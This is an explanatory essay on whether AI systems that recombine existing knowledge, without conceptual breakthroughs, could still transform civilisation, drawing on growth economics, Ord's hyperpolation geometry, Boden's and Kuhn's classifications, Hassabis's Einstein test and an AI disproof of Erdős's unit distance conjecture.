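# Could AI transform civilisation by recombining existing knowledge, without conceptual breakthroughs?

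## The question and the growth economics behind it

Economists attribute most of the long-run rise in living standards to productivity, and much of that to new ideas, such as better machines, drugs, crops and ways of organising work. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people produce such ideas, but many researchers think these systems only combine and extend what people already know, and cannot originate new concepts as Albert Einstein did. If they are right, the question is whether AI could still change civilisation as much as industrialisation or the computer did.

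A *conceptual breakthrough* is a new concept or framework that changes which questions and answers people can state. General relativity is the usual example. *Recombination* means making a new idea or product by joining existing ones. *Interpolative innovation* is somewhat broader and covers anything new and useful that comes from combining, filling in or modestly extending known ideas without a conceptual breakthrough.

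Two imaginary AI systems show the difference between recombining knowledge and making a conceptual breakthrough. The first has access to everything chemists have published and searches until it has found every useful combination: a better battery electrolyte, a cheaper catalyst for fertiliser, a drug made from molecular fragments that chemists already use. It needs only concepts that are already in the textbooks. The second starts with only the physics of 1900 and arrives at quantum mechanics, in which atoms absorb and emit energy in fixed amounts and matter behaves in some respects like a wave. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, the first system's method could not produce quantum mechanics. His *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) counts it, along with Mendelian inheritance and non-Euclidean geometry, among the ideas that did more than fill gaps between earlier ideas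 or continue them in the same direction.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn much the same contrast within AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) asks whether that research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not need to in order to automate its own development. Researchers mostly take a working system, enlarge some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appear only occasionally. Clark concedes that progress without new insights would be slower. His argument also concerns a field where experiments run on computers and produce results quickly, so extending it to medicine or manufacturing would require further argument.

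Discussions of this subject often merge the question of whether AI systems can originate concepts with the question of what would follow if they can't. People who agree that current systems can't do this disagree about the consequences. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that they can't and concludes that they will not compress a century of science into a decade. Clark thinks that they can't for now but expects enormous change anyway. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, writing in the Taipei Times (2026), assumes for the sake of argument that future systems can generate novel solutions, but still denies that they would be humanity's last invention.

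Some well-known evidence bears on only one of the questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports. Success would show that a system can originate concepts, but failure would be little evidence about what it could do with the concepts it has. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive "a century in a decade" of technological progress, but its argument is about AI that can substitute for human researchers, and its list of the last century's advances includes quantum theory and the structure of DNA. Its conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to AI that cannot make conceptual breakthroughs.

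### The argument in five premises

The case for very large change without conceptual breakthroughs needs five claims.

1. AI systems can combine and extend known ideas but cannot originate concepts.
2. Much valuable innovation needs no new concept.
3. The supply of such innovation does not soon run out.
4. The innovations reach use quickly.
5. The resulting change is large enough to count as civilisational.

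Premise 1 claims that AI systems can combine and extend ideas but cannot originate concepts. Only the first claim supports the conclusion. The second is a concession to sceptics, since large change would be more likely if it were false. Ord and Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, are among those who make this concession. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that generative AI has mastered induction (finding statistical patterns) and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction (making new explanatory hypotheses). Researchers who see recent AI results in mathematics and science as original reject the concession.

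Wolf also wrote in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that language models had not produced any new knowledge, even by connecting previously unrelated facts. That claim now looks too strong. Clark cites a report by mathematicians that a system built on Google's Gemini appears to have solved, on its own, a slightly non-trivial open problem posed by Paul Erdős.

Wolf's more durable objection is to premise 2. He holds that paradigm shifts, though rare, account for "the lion's share" of scientific progress over a century and that the rest is mostly noise. He later made a version of this point, saying that inventing a game as complex as Go is a bigger challenge than mastering it (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, the economics paper *Finding Needles in Haystacks* treats innovation as often a search for useful new combinations of existing knowledge, with examples including genomics, drug discovery and materials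 science. Wolf counts the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, for gene editing as a paradigm shift, but one could equally describe it as a known mechanism put to a new purpose. How much innovation needs a new concept therefore depends a good deal on how one classifies such cases.

The same disagreement applies to AI research. Clark thinks routine engineering produces most of the field's progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord doubts that coding is the bottleneck, because researchers must also decide which experiments to run and spot the important conceptual problems.

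Economists who believe that good ideas are becoming harder to find have reason to doubt premise 3. Its defenders can appeal to the arithmetic of combining ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* sets out this arithmetic, drawing on the work of the economist Martin Weitzman. A stock of 100 ideas makes 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, the stock grows to 149 ideas, which gives 6,076 pairs that nobody has yet tried. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, and the result depends on it holding.

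Frey disputes premise 4. He argues that discovery is a chain that fails at its weakest link, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did in 1986 because of a small rubber seal. An AI system might greatly speed up early medical research, but patients gain nothing until a drug has passed clinical trials, won approval and gone into production at scale. Much practical knowledge is also never written down. Foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories to learn what blueprints did not contain. Clark accepts a version of the weakest-link argument, which he calls "Amdahl's Law" for the economy, after a rule in computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Economists have built this idea into growth models but disagree on how much it matters. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models in which such bottlenecks prevent runaway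 growth, and one in which runaway growth remains possible if automation advances fast enough.

Some economists dispute Premise 5. They estimate AI's effect task by task and arrive at small totals. One of them, Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the likely effect "material but not transformative" in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). There is also disagreement about what "transformative" should mean.

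### Training and the inference to recombination

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had up to 175 billion. In pre-training, developers feed the model vast amounts of text and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next word more accurately. They then fine-tune the model, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe two common steps in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. One trains the model to recognise instructions instead of merely continuing a text. The other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the answers that people prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines whether an answer is correct.

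People understandably infer from this that a model can only recombine existing knowledge, because pre-training rewards agreement with what people have written. Wolf's example is Copernicus, whose proposal that the earth orbits the sun contradicted nearly everything he had to learn from. A model that made such a prediction during pre-training would have scored badly. Reinforcement learning could in principle lead further, since it rewards a correct answer whether or not any human has given it before. But *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found evidence against this. The researchers let models attempt each problem many times and counted a success if any attempt was right. They concluded that the lines of reasoning in the models trained with reinforcement learning were already within the range of what the original models could produce. *When Is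 Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises a pattern in which the extra training helped when a model had few attempts, but the original model often did better when there were many.

By contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning did build new complex skills, provided the model already had the component skills. This is a real gain in ability, and it can fairly be described as recombination. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) leaves open whether reinforcement learning can add abilities beyond those from pre-training.

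None of this proves a limit. Developers choose what to reward but not the internal method the model learns for earning it, and a method good enough to predict scientific writing might be good for other things too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "folk-theory" for the view that deep learning systems interpolate well and extrapolate badly, and describes work that disputes it. The dispute is partly about what "interpolate" and "extrapolate" mean.

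### Productivity, level effects and growth effects

Output per person is the value of what an economy produces in a year divided by its population. It can rise because people work more hours or have more machines to work with. Over long periods, though, sustained growth depends mainly on getting more value from the same or fewer inputs, as *AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the standard finding. Economists measure this with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain:

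TFP growth = output growth − *a* × capital growth − (1 − *a*) × labour growth

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. With *a* at one third, if output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3 per cent. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of reorganisation and measurement errors as well as inventions, so it is only a rough measure of technical progress.

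A new technology can raise output in two ways. A *level effect* is a one-off rise, after which the economy grows at its old rate from a higher base. A *growth effect* is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows by 2 per cent a year. A technology with a level effect might add a total of 10 per cent to output over the first decade and nothing further after that. One with a growth effect might raise annual growth to 3 per cent permanently.

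| Years from now | No new technology | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,922 |

The two paths are practically the same after ten years, but after a century the economy with the growth effect is more than twice the size of the one with the level effect. Ten years of good productivity figures alone are therefore not enough to distinguish between the two effects.

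*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Once everybody had electric light, output per hour was permanently higher but grew no faster than before. Arnon's projection for generative AI has nearly the same shape. He estimates that 40 per cent of American output is exposed to the technology and that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of that, or a little over 9 per cent of output. Labour savings in those tasks start at about 25 per cent. Multiplying the automated share of output by the savings gives a gain of roughly 2.3 per cent, or less after allowing for costs other than labour. Arnon expects both the share and the savings to grow, and projects that TFP and output will be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than they would otherwise be. The boost to annual growth peaks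 at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades to less than 0.04.

These figures are narrower in scope than the question about recombination, because Arnon counts only savings on tasks that people already do. He explicitly leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. A system that found new battery materials would contribute in those ways. His estimate is better read as the value of AI if it invents nothing, given his assumptions about cost and adoption.

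Once invention is included, whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect depends largely on premise 3. If known ideas contain a fixed stock of useful combinations, AI could work through it faster than people would have, and growth would then fall back. If each discovery makes further ones possible, faster growth could last. A level effect can still be large. An economy that grew tenfold in thirty years and then returned to 2 per cent a year would have had only a level effect, but most people would call it transformed.

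Baily and his co-authors describe two kinds of technology that affect growth for longer than the light bulb did. A *general-purpose technology*, such as the electric dynamo, spreads widely, prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it, and keeps improving, which starts the process again. An *invention in the method of invention*, such as the microscope, makes research cheaper or more effective. In both cases, people supplied the ideas, and the technology made more of them possible or worth pursuing. So even if AI systems cannot originate concepts, that does not rule out an effect of this size.

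Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs to both groups. The evidence is stronger for improvement than for adoption. Through 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A representative survey by the US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI of any sort in March 2026, while a McKinsey survey weighted towards large corporations found 88 per cent in November 2025. Half of American workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

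Wide adoption alone would not make AI transformative. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg with the view that a general-purpose technology's impact depends on complementary innovation across many sectors. Firms have to redesign processes and reorganise work before the gains appear, and productivity statistics may look weak in the meantime.

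## Interpolation, extrapolation and conceptual invention

People who think AI systems cannot originate concepts often say the systems only *interpolate* between the examples they learned from. Interpolation and *extrapolation* are mathematical terms with exact meanings. Ord thinks there is another way of generalising besides these two, which he calls *hyperpolation*, and that much of the originality in science and art depends on it.

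### Ord's geometric definitions

Suppose a metallurgist has measured the strength of several alloys and wants to estimate the strength of a new one. Each alloy is a point, with one coordinate for the amount of each ingredient. A weighted average of the known points, in which every weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, is a *convex combination*. All the convex combinations together make up the *convex hull*, which for two points is the line segment between them. If the weights only have to add up to 1, so that some can be negative or larger than 1, the result is an *affine combination*. All of these together make up the *affine hull*, which for two points is the whole line through them, continuing forever in both directions. Ord then defines his terms as follows:

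- *Interpolation* means estimating a value at a new point inside the convex hull.
- *Extrapolation* means doing so at a point outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull.
- *Hyperpolation* means doing so at a point outside both.

If the known points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), an estimate at (1, 0) is interpolation, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. An estimate at (6, 0) is extrapolation, with weights of −0.5 and 1.5. No weights give (2, 1), because both known points have a second coordinate of zero, so an estimate there is hyperpolation. A metallurgist who has only tried iron with different amounts of carbon is hyperpolating when she estimates the effect of adding chromium.

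It may seem impossible to say anything useful about a direction in which the known examples do not vary. Ord's main example shows that it can be done. Scientists measure a curve very precisely and find that its formula is

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

They then ask what surface this curve might be a slice of. They could assume that the height never changes in the new direction, *y*. But 400 is an odd number to find in a formula, and it is also the square of 20. Replacing it with y² gives

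f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

Here √(x² + y²) is the distance from the point (x, y) to the centre. The surface is therefore a circular ripple, like the one a stone makes in a pond. The original curve is the ripple's height along a straight line that passes 20 units from the centre.

Measurements on the line now give information about points that are not on it. The point on the line at x = 15 is √(225 + 400) = 25 units from the centre. Since the ripple is circular, the surface has the same height at every other point 25 units from the centre, such as (7, 24). The line never comes closer to the centre than 20 units, so predictions for the innermost part of the ripple depend entirely on the formula being right.

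Infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve, so the ripple is not the only one that fits the data. Ord conjectures that it is the best answer, apart from a mirror image centred on the other side of the line, because the whole surface has a simpler formula than the slice. He connects this with abduction, the kind of inference that Zahavy thinks language models lack.

Some AI systems already hyperpolate in one sense. Image-to-video models, trained on many videos, take a photograph of a single moment and predict the frames that would follow. This is hyperpolation if the photograph is the only known example, but Ord thinks it is probably mostly interpolation and extrapolation if the training videos also count as known examples.

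### Why strict interpolation hardly ever occurs

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that AI systems almost never interpolate in the strict sense, which requires a new point to lie within the convex hull of the known points. A new point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every known point in at least one direction, and there are more directions in which this can happen when the data have more dimensions.

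Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the known points approaches zero if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and approaches one if there are more. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes the limit as *d* grows. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel has three colour values. They conclude that image-recognition systems extrapolate nearly all the time and, because these systems work well, that being outside the hull is a poor sign that a system will fail.

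Strict interpolation also appears to be rare when images are compared by a neural network's learned representations instead of their pixels. A learned representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that the network produces for each image, and images of similar things tend to be close together in it. The researchers tested whether new images lie between old ones in the representations of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that uses 512 numbers per image. They randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers and measured how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. For ImageNet, a collection with about a million training photographs, the share was 90 per cent with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. With all 512, it would be practically zero.

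So the strict definition is still unsatisfactory when applied to a learned representation, and a looser one works better. Ord points out that the positions of all the world's mobile phones, plotted in three dimensions, would lie on the curved surface of the Earth. On a perfect sphere, a new phone in the middle of London would be outside the convex hull of the others, because the straight lines between them run underground, but most people would still say it was between them. Ord therefore suggests measuring interpolation and extrapolation along the curved surface that the data occupy, and reserving the term "hyperpolation" for points off the surface, such as a satellite. The experiments with ResNet-18 used straight lines, so they do not show that interpolation in this curved sense is rare. But applying this definition requires inferring the surface from a limited number of examples, and different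 networks will represent it differently.

Ord's strict definition of hyperpolation has a similar problem. If every known point is on one line, adding one point slightly off the line expands the affine hull to a whole plane, and everything else in the plane then counts as extrapolation rather than hyperpolation. The affine hull of a million photographs that vary independently enough would fill all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image. Almost every new image would then count as extrapolation, whether a routine snapshot or a picture in a new style of art.

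Taken literally, the claim that AI systems only interpolate is therefore false. It can still be a useful metaphor about a space of ideas, but the geometry does not determine what the dimensions of that space are. Hyperpolation in the strict sense is also not the same as a conceptual breakthrough. Adding chromium to steel is a new direction for someone who has only tried carbon, but it requires no new concept, because chromium is already a known element.

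### Classifications by process, achievement and effect

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory of molecules or a kind of music. *Transformational* creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her example is the chemist Friedrich August Kekulé, who dropped the rule that the carbon atoms in an organic molecule form an open string. This allowed benzene to be a ring and gave chemists a whole new class of compounds to study.

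Ord sees a close connection between transformational creativity and hyperpolation, since Boden also writes about adding or altering the dimensions of a space. But the two classifications don't always match. One of Boden's examples of combinational creativity is the model of the atom that Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr developed by analogy with the solar system. That model was a step towards quantum mechanics, which Ord counts as a move in a fundamentally new direction.

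They disagree because they are classifying different things. Boden defines her types of creativity by the psychological process that produces an idea, while Ord looks at where the idea lies relative to earlier ones. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), looked at what happens to a scientific community. In *normal science*, researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, which Kuhn called a paradigm. In *revolutionary science*, they replace the framework, usually after meeting problems they cannot solve within it. Someone could therefore produce an idea by combining existing ones, and that idea could still revolutionise a scientific field.

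Hassabis's classification for AI has three levels: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces it to his remarks at an October 2023 panel held by CBMM, a centre for research on intelligence (CBMM, 2023). He has since illustrated invention, the top level, mostly with examples. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) distinguishes solving a hard problem from posing one worth solving, such as the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics. Hassabis thinks posing such a problem is much harder and that AI systems cannot yet do it.

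### Proteins and the game of Go

The table applies the four classifications to five cases. Hassabis has discussed move 37, the invention of Go and general relativity in these terms. The other entries apply the definitions, and some are debatable.

| Case | Ord | Boden | Hassabis | Kuhn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Interpolation or extrapolation | Exploratory | Short of invention | Normal science |
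| AlphaGo's move 37 | Depends on the examples chosen | Combinational or exploratory | Short of invention | Does not apply |
| Inventing Go | Probably hyperpolation | Transformational | Invention | Does not apply |
| Natural selection | Hyperpolation | Combinational in origin, transformational in effect | Probably invention | Revolutionary science |
| General relativity | Hyperpolation | Transformational | Invention | Revolutionary science |

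A result can be difficult and valuable without being conceptually new, and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure are an example. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, which strongly affect what they do. Biologists had been trying to predict these shapes for fifty years. The problem matters for drug discovery, and it is hard because an average protein could in principle fold in about 10^300 ways. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and then predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. This was normal science in Kuhn's sense, because biologists already knew what question they were asking, what an answer would look like and how to check it.

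Move 37 is harder to classify. In 2016 the DeepMind program AlphaGo played Lee Sae Dol, a world champion at the board game Go. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that commentators thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, until the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. The move was well outside the human games but within the space of positions that the rules allow, so its classification depends on which of the two it is compared with. Boden described the surprising moves of the earlier chess program Deep Blue as new combinations of moves, and the same description would fit Move 37. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and still found new strategies,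 so it is even harder to describe as interpolating human knowledge.

Hassabis regards move 37 as a glimpse of creativity but says that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. One could object that inventing a game is also just a search, through possible sets of rules instead of possible moves. Boden discusses the general objection that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. She replies that transformation changes some of the rules of the space, which exploration leaves as they are. This keeps the distinction but makes it depend on which rules one holds fixed.

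Inventing a game also differs from finding a move in how clearly success can be measured. AlphaGo could evaluate a move by whether it helped to win. Hassabis looks for problems with a clear objective like this, a very large number of possible combinations, and enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from. A program could easily generate millions of rule sets for board games, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether people will find a game worth studying for thousands of years.

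### The objection that breakthroughs are recombinations

Natural selection and general relativity are the clearest breakthroughs in the table, yet both drew on existing ideas. Charles Darwin used his knowledge of how breeders select animals and Thomas Malthus's argument that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at much the same theory independently and also credited Malthus. Einstein used the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, his own special theory of relativity, and the old observation that all objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Budd and Scarfe ask more generally whether all creation is derivative. If it is, breakthroughs may not require a separate kind of thinking that AI systems lack, and a system that recombined ideas well enough could eventually produce them too.

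The best reply is that combining parts can produce something outside the space they came from. Ord observes that one could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, but the theory goes beyond the ideas in the Bible. Similarly, in mathematics, adding multiples of *x* and *y* produces only flat surfaces, but multiplying the same two variables produces a saddle-shaped surface, which no such sum can match.

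Boden describes a similar contrast between two programs that evolve images by random changes. Karl Sims let his program place one image-generating program inside another, and it often produced images with no visible resemblance to the earlier ones. The sculptor William Latham allowed only minor changes, such as altering a number, and got images that he could not have imagined himself but that were still recognisably in his style.

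This reply preserves the difference between breakthroughs and ordinary innovation, but it also weakens the usual argument for premise 1. Even if an AI system only recombines ideas, it could still originate concepts. To rule that out, one would also have to show that its ways of combining ideas never produce anything new, or that it cannot recognise valuable new results.

Recognising valuable new ideas may be harder than producing them. Ord makes this point about evolution. Mutations can in principle produce any sequence of DNA, so it is no mystery how evolution can arrive at an entirely new kind of organism. The important step is the environment's test of whether the organism survives. Boden thought in 2009 that combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers, because they could produce endless combinations but lacked the broad knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones.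 People may also reject transformations because they break accepted rules. Ignaz Semmelweis, for example, was ridiculed when he said that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

### A working definition of interpolative innovation

Breakthroughs can come from recombination, so the ingredients of an idea are not enough to classify it. An innovation is *interpolative* if it involves no conceptual breakthrough. It meets this condition if specialists could have stated the problem beforehand, and said what would count as a solution, using concepts they already had, and if they went on using essentially the same concepts afterwards.

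Protein-structure prediction and move 37 are interpolative by this test, and so is adding chromium to steel, even though it can be hyperpolation in Ord's strict sense. General relativity is not, because it let physicists ask how much the sun curves the space and time around it, a question that could not be posed in Newton's theory. Natural selection is a closer case, because naturalists were already asking where species came from. But it changed the questions they asked afterwards, since a biologist could now explain a peacock's tail by its effect on reproduction, without supposing that anyone had designed it. Natural selection therefore counts as a breakthrough here, even though it is a recombination.

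The definition leaves some cases unclear. Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, because even a trivial rule change makes something new possible. Someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental, and experts may disagree, as they could over using CRISPR for gene editing. The invention of Go is also hard to classify, because a new game does not answer a question anyone had asked and no reliable record survives of how it happened.

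It can also be unclear whether one is classifying an AI system's work or the whole project's. From the 1970s onwards, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a family of programs called BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's third law and other laws of physics from the original data. The researchers had programmed them to look for simple mathematical relationships. Boden notes that the real breakthrough by the scientists who first found these laws was arguably to ask whether mathematics could describe such events. A future project might likewise rely on a person for a new concept and on a machine for everything else, in which case the project as a whole would not be interpolative even though the machine's part was.

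The hardest case to classify is a long series of small steps. Evolution got from single cells to eyes and brains through many small changes, and Boden says that few if any of these were transformations on their own. Suppose AI systems made thousands of modest extensions to biology or engineering, each building on the last. Each extension might be interpolative, even though the final result needed concepts that nobody had at the start.

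## Whether current AI systems are limited to known concepts

Writing about hyperpolation in 2024, Ord noted that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, had produced no new results in mathematics or science. But in 2026, AI systems answered several mathematical questions that had been open since the 1930s and 1940s. These results are good evidence that AI systems can combine and extend known ideas, as premise 1 claims, but weaker evidence that they can originate concepts, because people had already stated the problems.

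### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis presented a more direct test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The system would have to derive general relativity from what was known in 1911. Asia Business Daily reports that he expects AGI some time after 2030. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for* that Hassabis returned to the test in June, and that today's models would probably fail it.

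Running the test fairly would be difficult. Existing models were trained on texts about relativity, so developers would have to train a new one on texts that predate it. Independent experts would compile those texts and set the problem. Physicists of the time could do experiments, so the system should be able to request results that they could have obtained. It would run until it produced an answer or stopped without one.

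The answer could leak in through a modern preface to an old textbook, or through the instructions. Asking whether gravity might be a property of space reveals most of the theory. Even mentioning Mercury would be a hint. Its orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but few scientists thought this threatened Newton's theory. Most blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. Someone who knows the answer would find it hard to write instructions that gave Mercury no more attention than it received at the time.

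A 1911 cutoff also leaves part of the answer in the training texts. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle, and he published the idea that year. The system would still have to see that gravity could be described as the curvature of space and time, as Einstein did in 1912, and then find the right equations. A test of the whole achievement would need training texts that end in 1906.

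Some results would also be hard to interpret. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so a system might fail because it had learned too little physics or language. A system might also get the concepts right and the equations wrong. In 1913, Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already treated gravity as curvature but had the wrong field equations, so Einstein would have failed the test at that point if it accepted only the finished theory.

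### The argument of *LLMs can't jump*

Zahavy's case that language models would fail rests on the history of general relativity. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In it, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and checks these against experience. Zahavy then asks which kind of inference could produce the jump, using a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A wet street can illustrate all three kinds:

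- *Deduction* goes from a rule (rain wets the street) and a case (it rained) to a result (the street is wet).
- *Induction* goes from many cases of rain and many wet streets to the rule.
- *Abduction* goes from a wet street to the explanation that it rained or, if no known rule explains what happened, to a new rule.

The argument is that Einstein must have reached his axioms by abduction, because neither deduction nor induction could have produced them. Nobody can deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them. Induction would have failed because almost no data conflicted with Newton's theory. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, as Newton assumed, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and it could have explained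 Mercury's orbit more easily by adding a hidden planet than by replacing the theory.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and that it could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and Maxwell's theory of light. But he thinks it could not come up with the new assumptions itself, because Einstein found them by imagining physical sensations, such as what a physicist would feel in an elevator accelerating through deep space. He concludes that AI needs *world models*, which simulate physical surroundings and let a system intervene in them.

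His account explains why fitting data was not enough for Einstein, but the step to physical sensation is much weaker. The elevator argument can be written in a few lines of algebra. If *W* is a body's gravitational mass, *M* its inertial mass and *g* the strength of gravity, Newton's laws give its acceleration as

a = (W/M) × g

Experiments show that W/M is the same for every body, and with suitable units it equals 1. Everything therefore falls with acceleration *g*. In an elevator that accelerates upwards at *g*, far from any planet, the floor also accelerates towards every released object at *g*, so no experiment with falling objects can distinguish this from gravity. Einstein went further and proposed that no experiment of any kind could, including one with light, which implies that gravity bends light. Physical imagination may well have led him to this proposal, but one can state it and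 work out its consequences without any bodily sensation. His example shows that simulation is one way to reach a new axiom, but not whether there are others.

Other examples in the same paper involve strong convictions about how the world must be, which a system might acquire from text. Zahavy says that Kepler relied on a Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the sun, and Marx on a kind of anger. He also concedes that ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require a leap to the most plausible explanation. The paper gives a reason to doubt that language models can originate physical theories, but it tests none of this on them, so it does not establish its claim that they are "structurally incapable" of doing so.

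Hassabis also thinks AI may need to understand the physical world. But his own neuroscience research suggests that imagination and recombination may not be so distinct. In 2007 he studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and found that memory and imagination seemed to share a mechanism. Albergotti summarises the finding by saying that memory rebuilds the past and imagination recombines its pieces into something new. On that account, Einstein's elevator thought experiment was also a recombination of pieces of his past experience.

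### The unit distance conjecture

Results in pure mathematics show how far current systems can go with existing concepts, though they do not refute Zahavy's claim about physical simulation, which he limits to the physical sciences. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946.

Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. He found that a grid does better if one counts a longer distance. Since 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², every point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the whole grid until √65 becomes 1 gives each of these points 16 neighbours at unit distance, where the ordinary grid gives four. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32 neighbours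 but needs a larger grid. Choosing the best number for each grid size gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this must happen with any arrangement. OpenAI's model proved that for some arrangements the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that the amount can be 0.014.

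The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes in this number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which the same prime splits into more and more factors. These factors combine in many ways to make numbers whose distance from zero is 1, and each such number produces many unit distances. The construction works only if the number systems can grow without their root discriminant, a measure of their complexity, also growing. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already proved in the 1960s that suitable systems exist.

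Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof's main tools to earlier work. Other researchers had used the same sequences of number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and a key counting step resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in this problem. Sawin explains that people had missed this because the obvious generalisation of Erdős's method gives the same bound for every fixed number system, so they had no reason to expect a sequence of systems to do better. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample and considered using larger and larger systems, but found the idea daunting.

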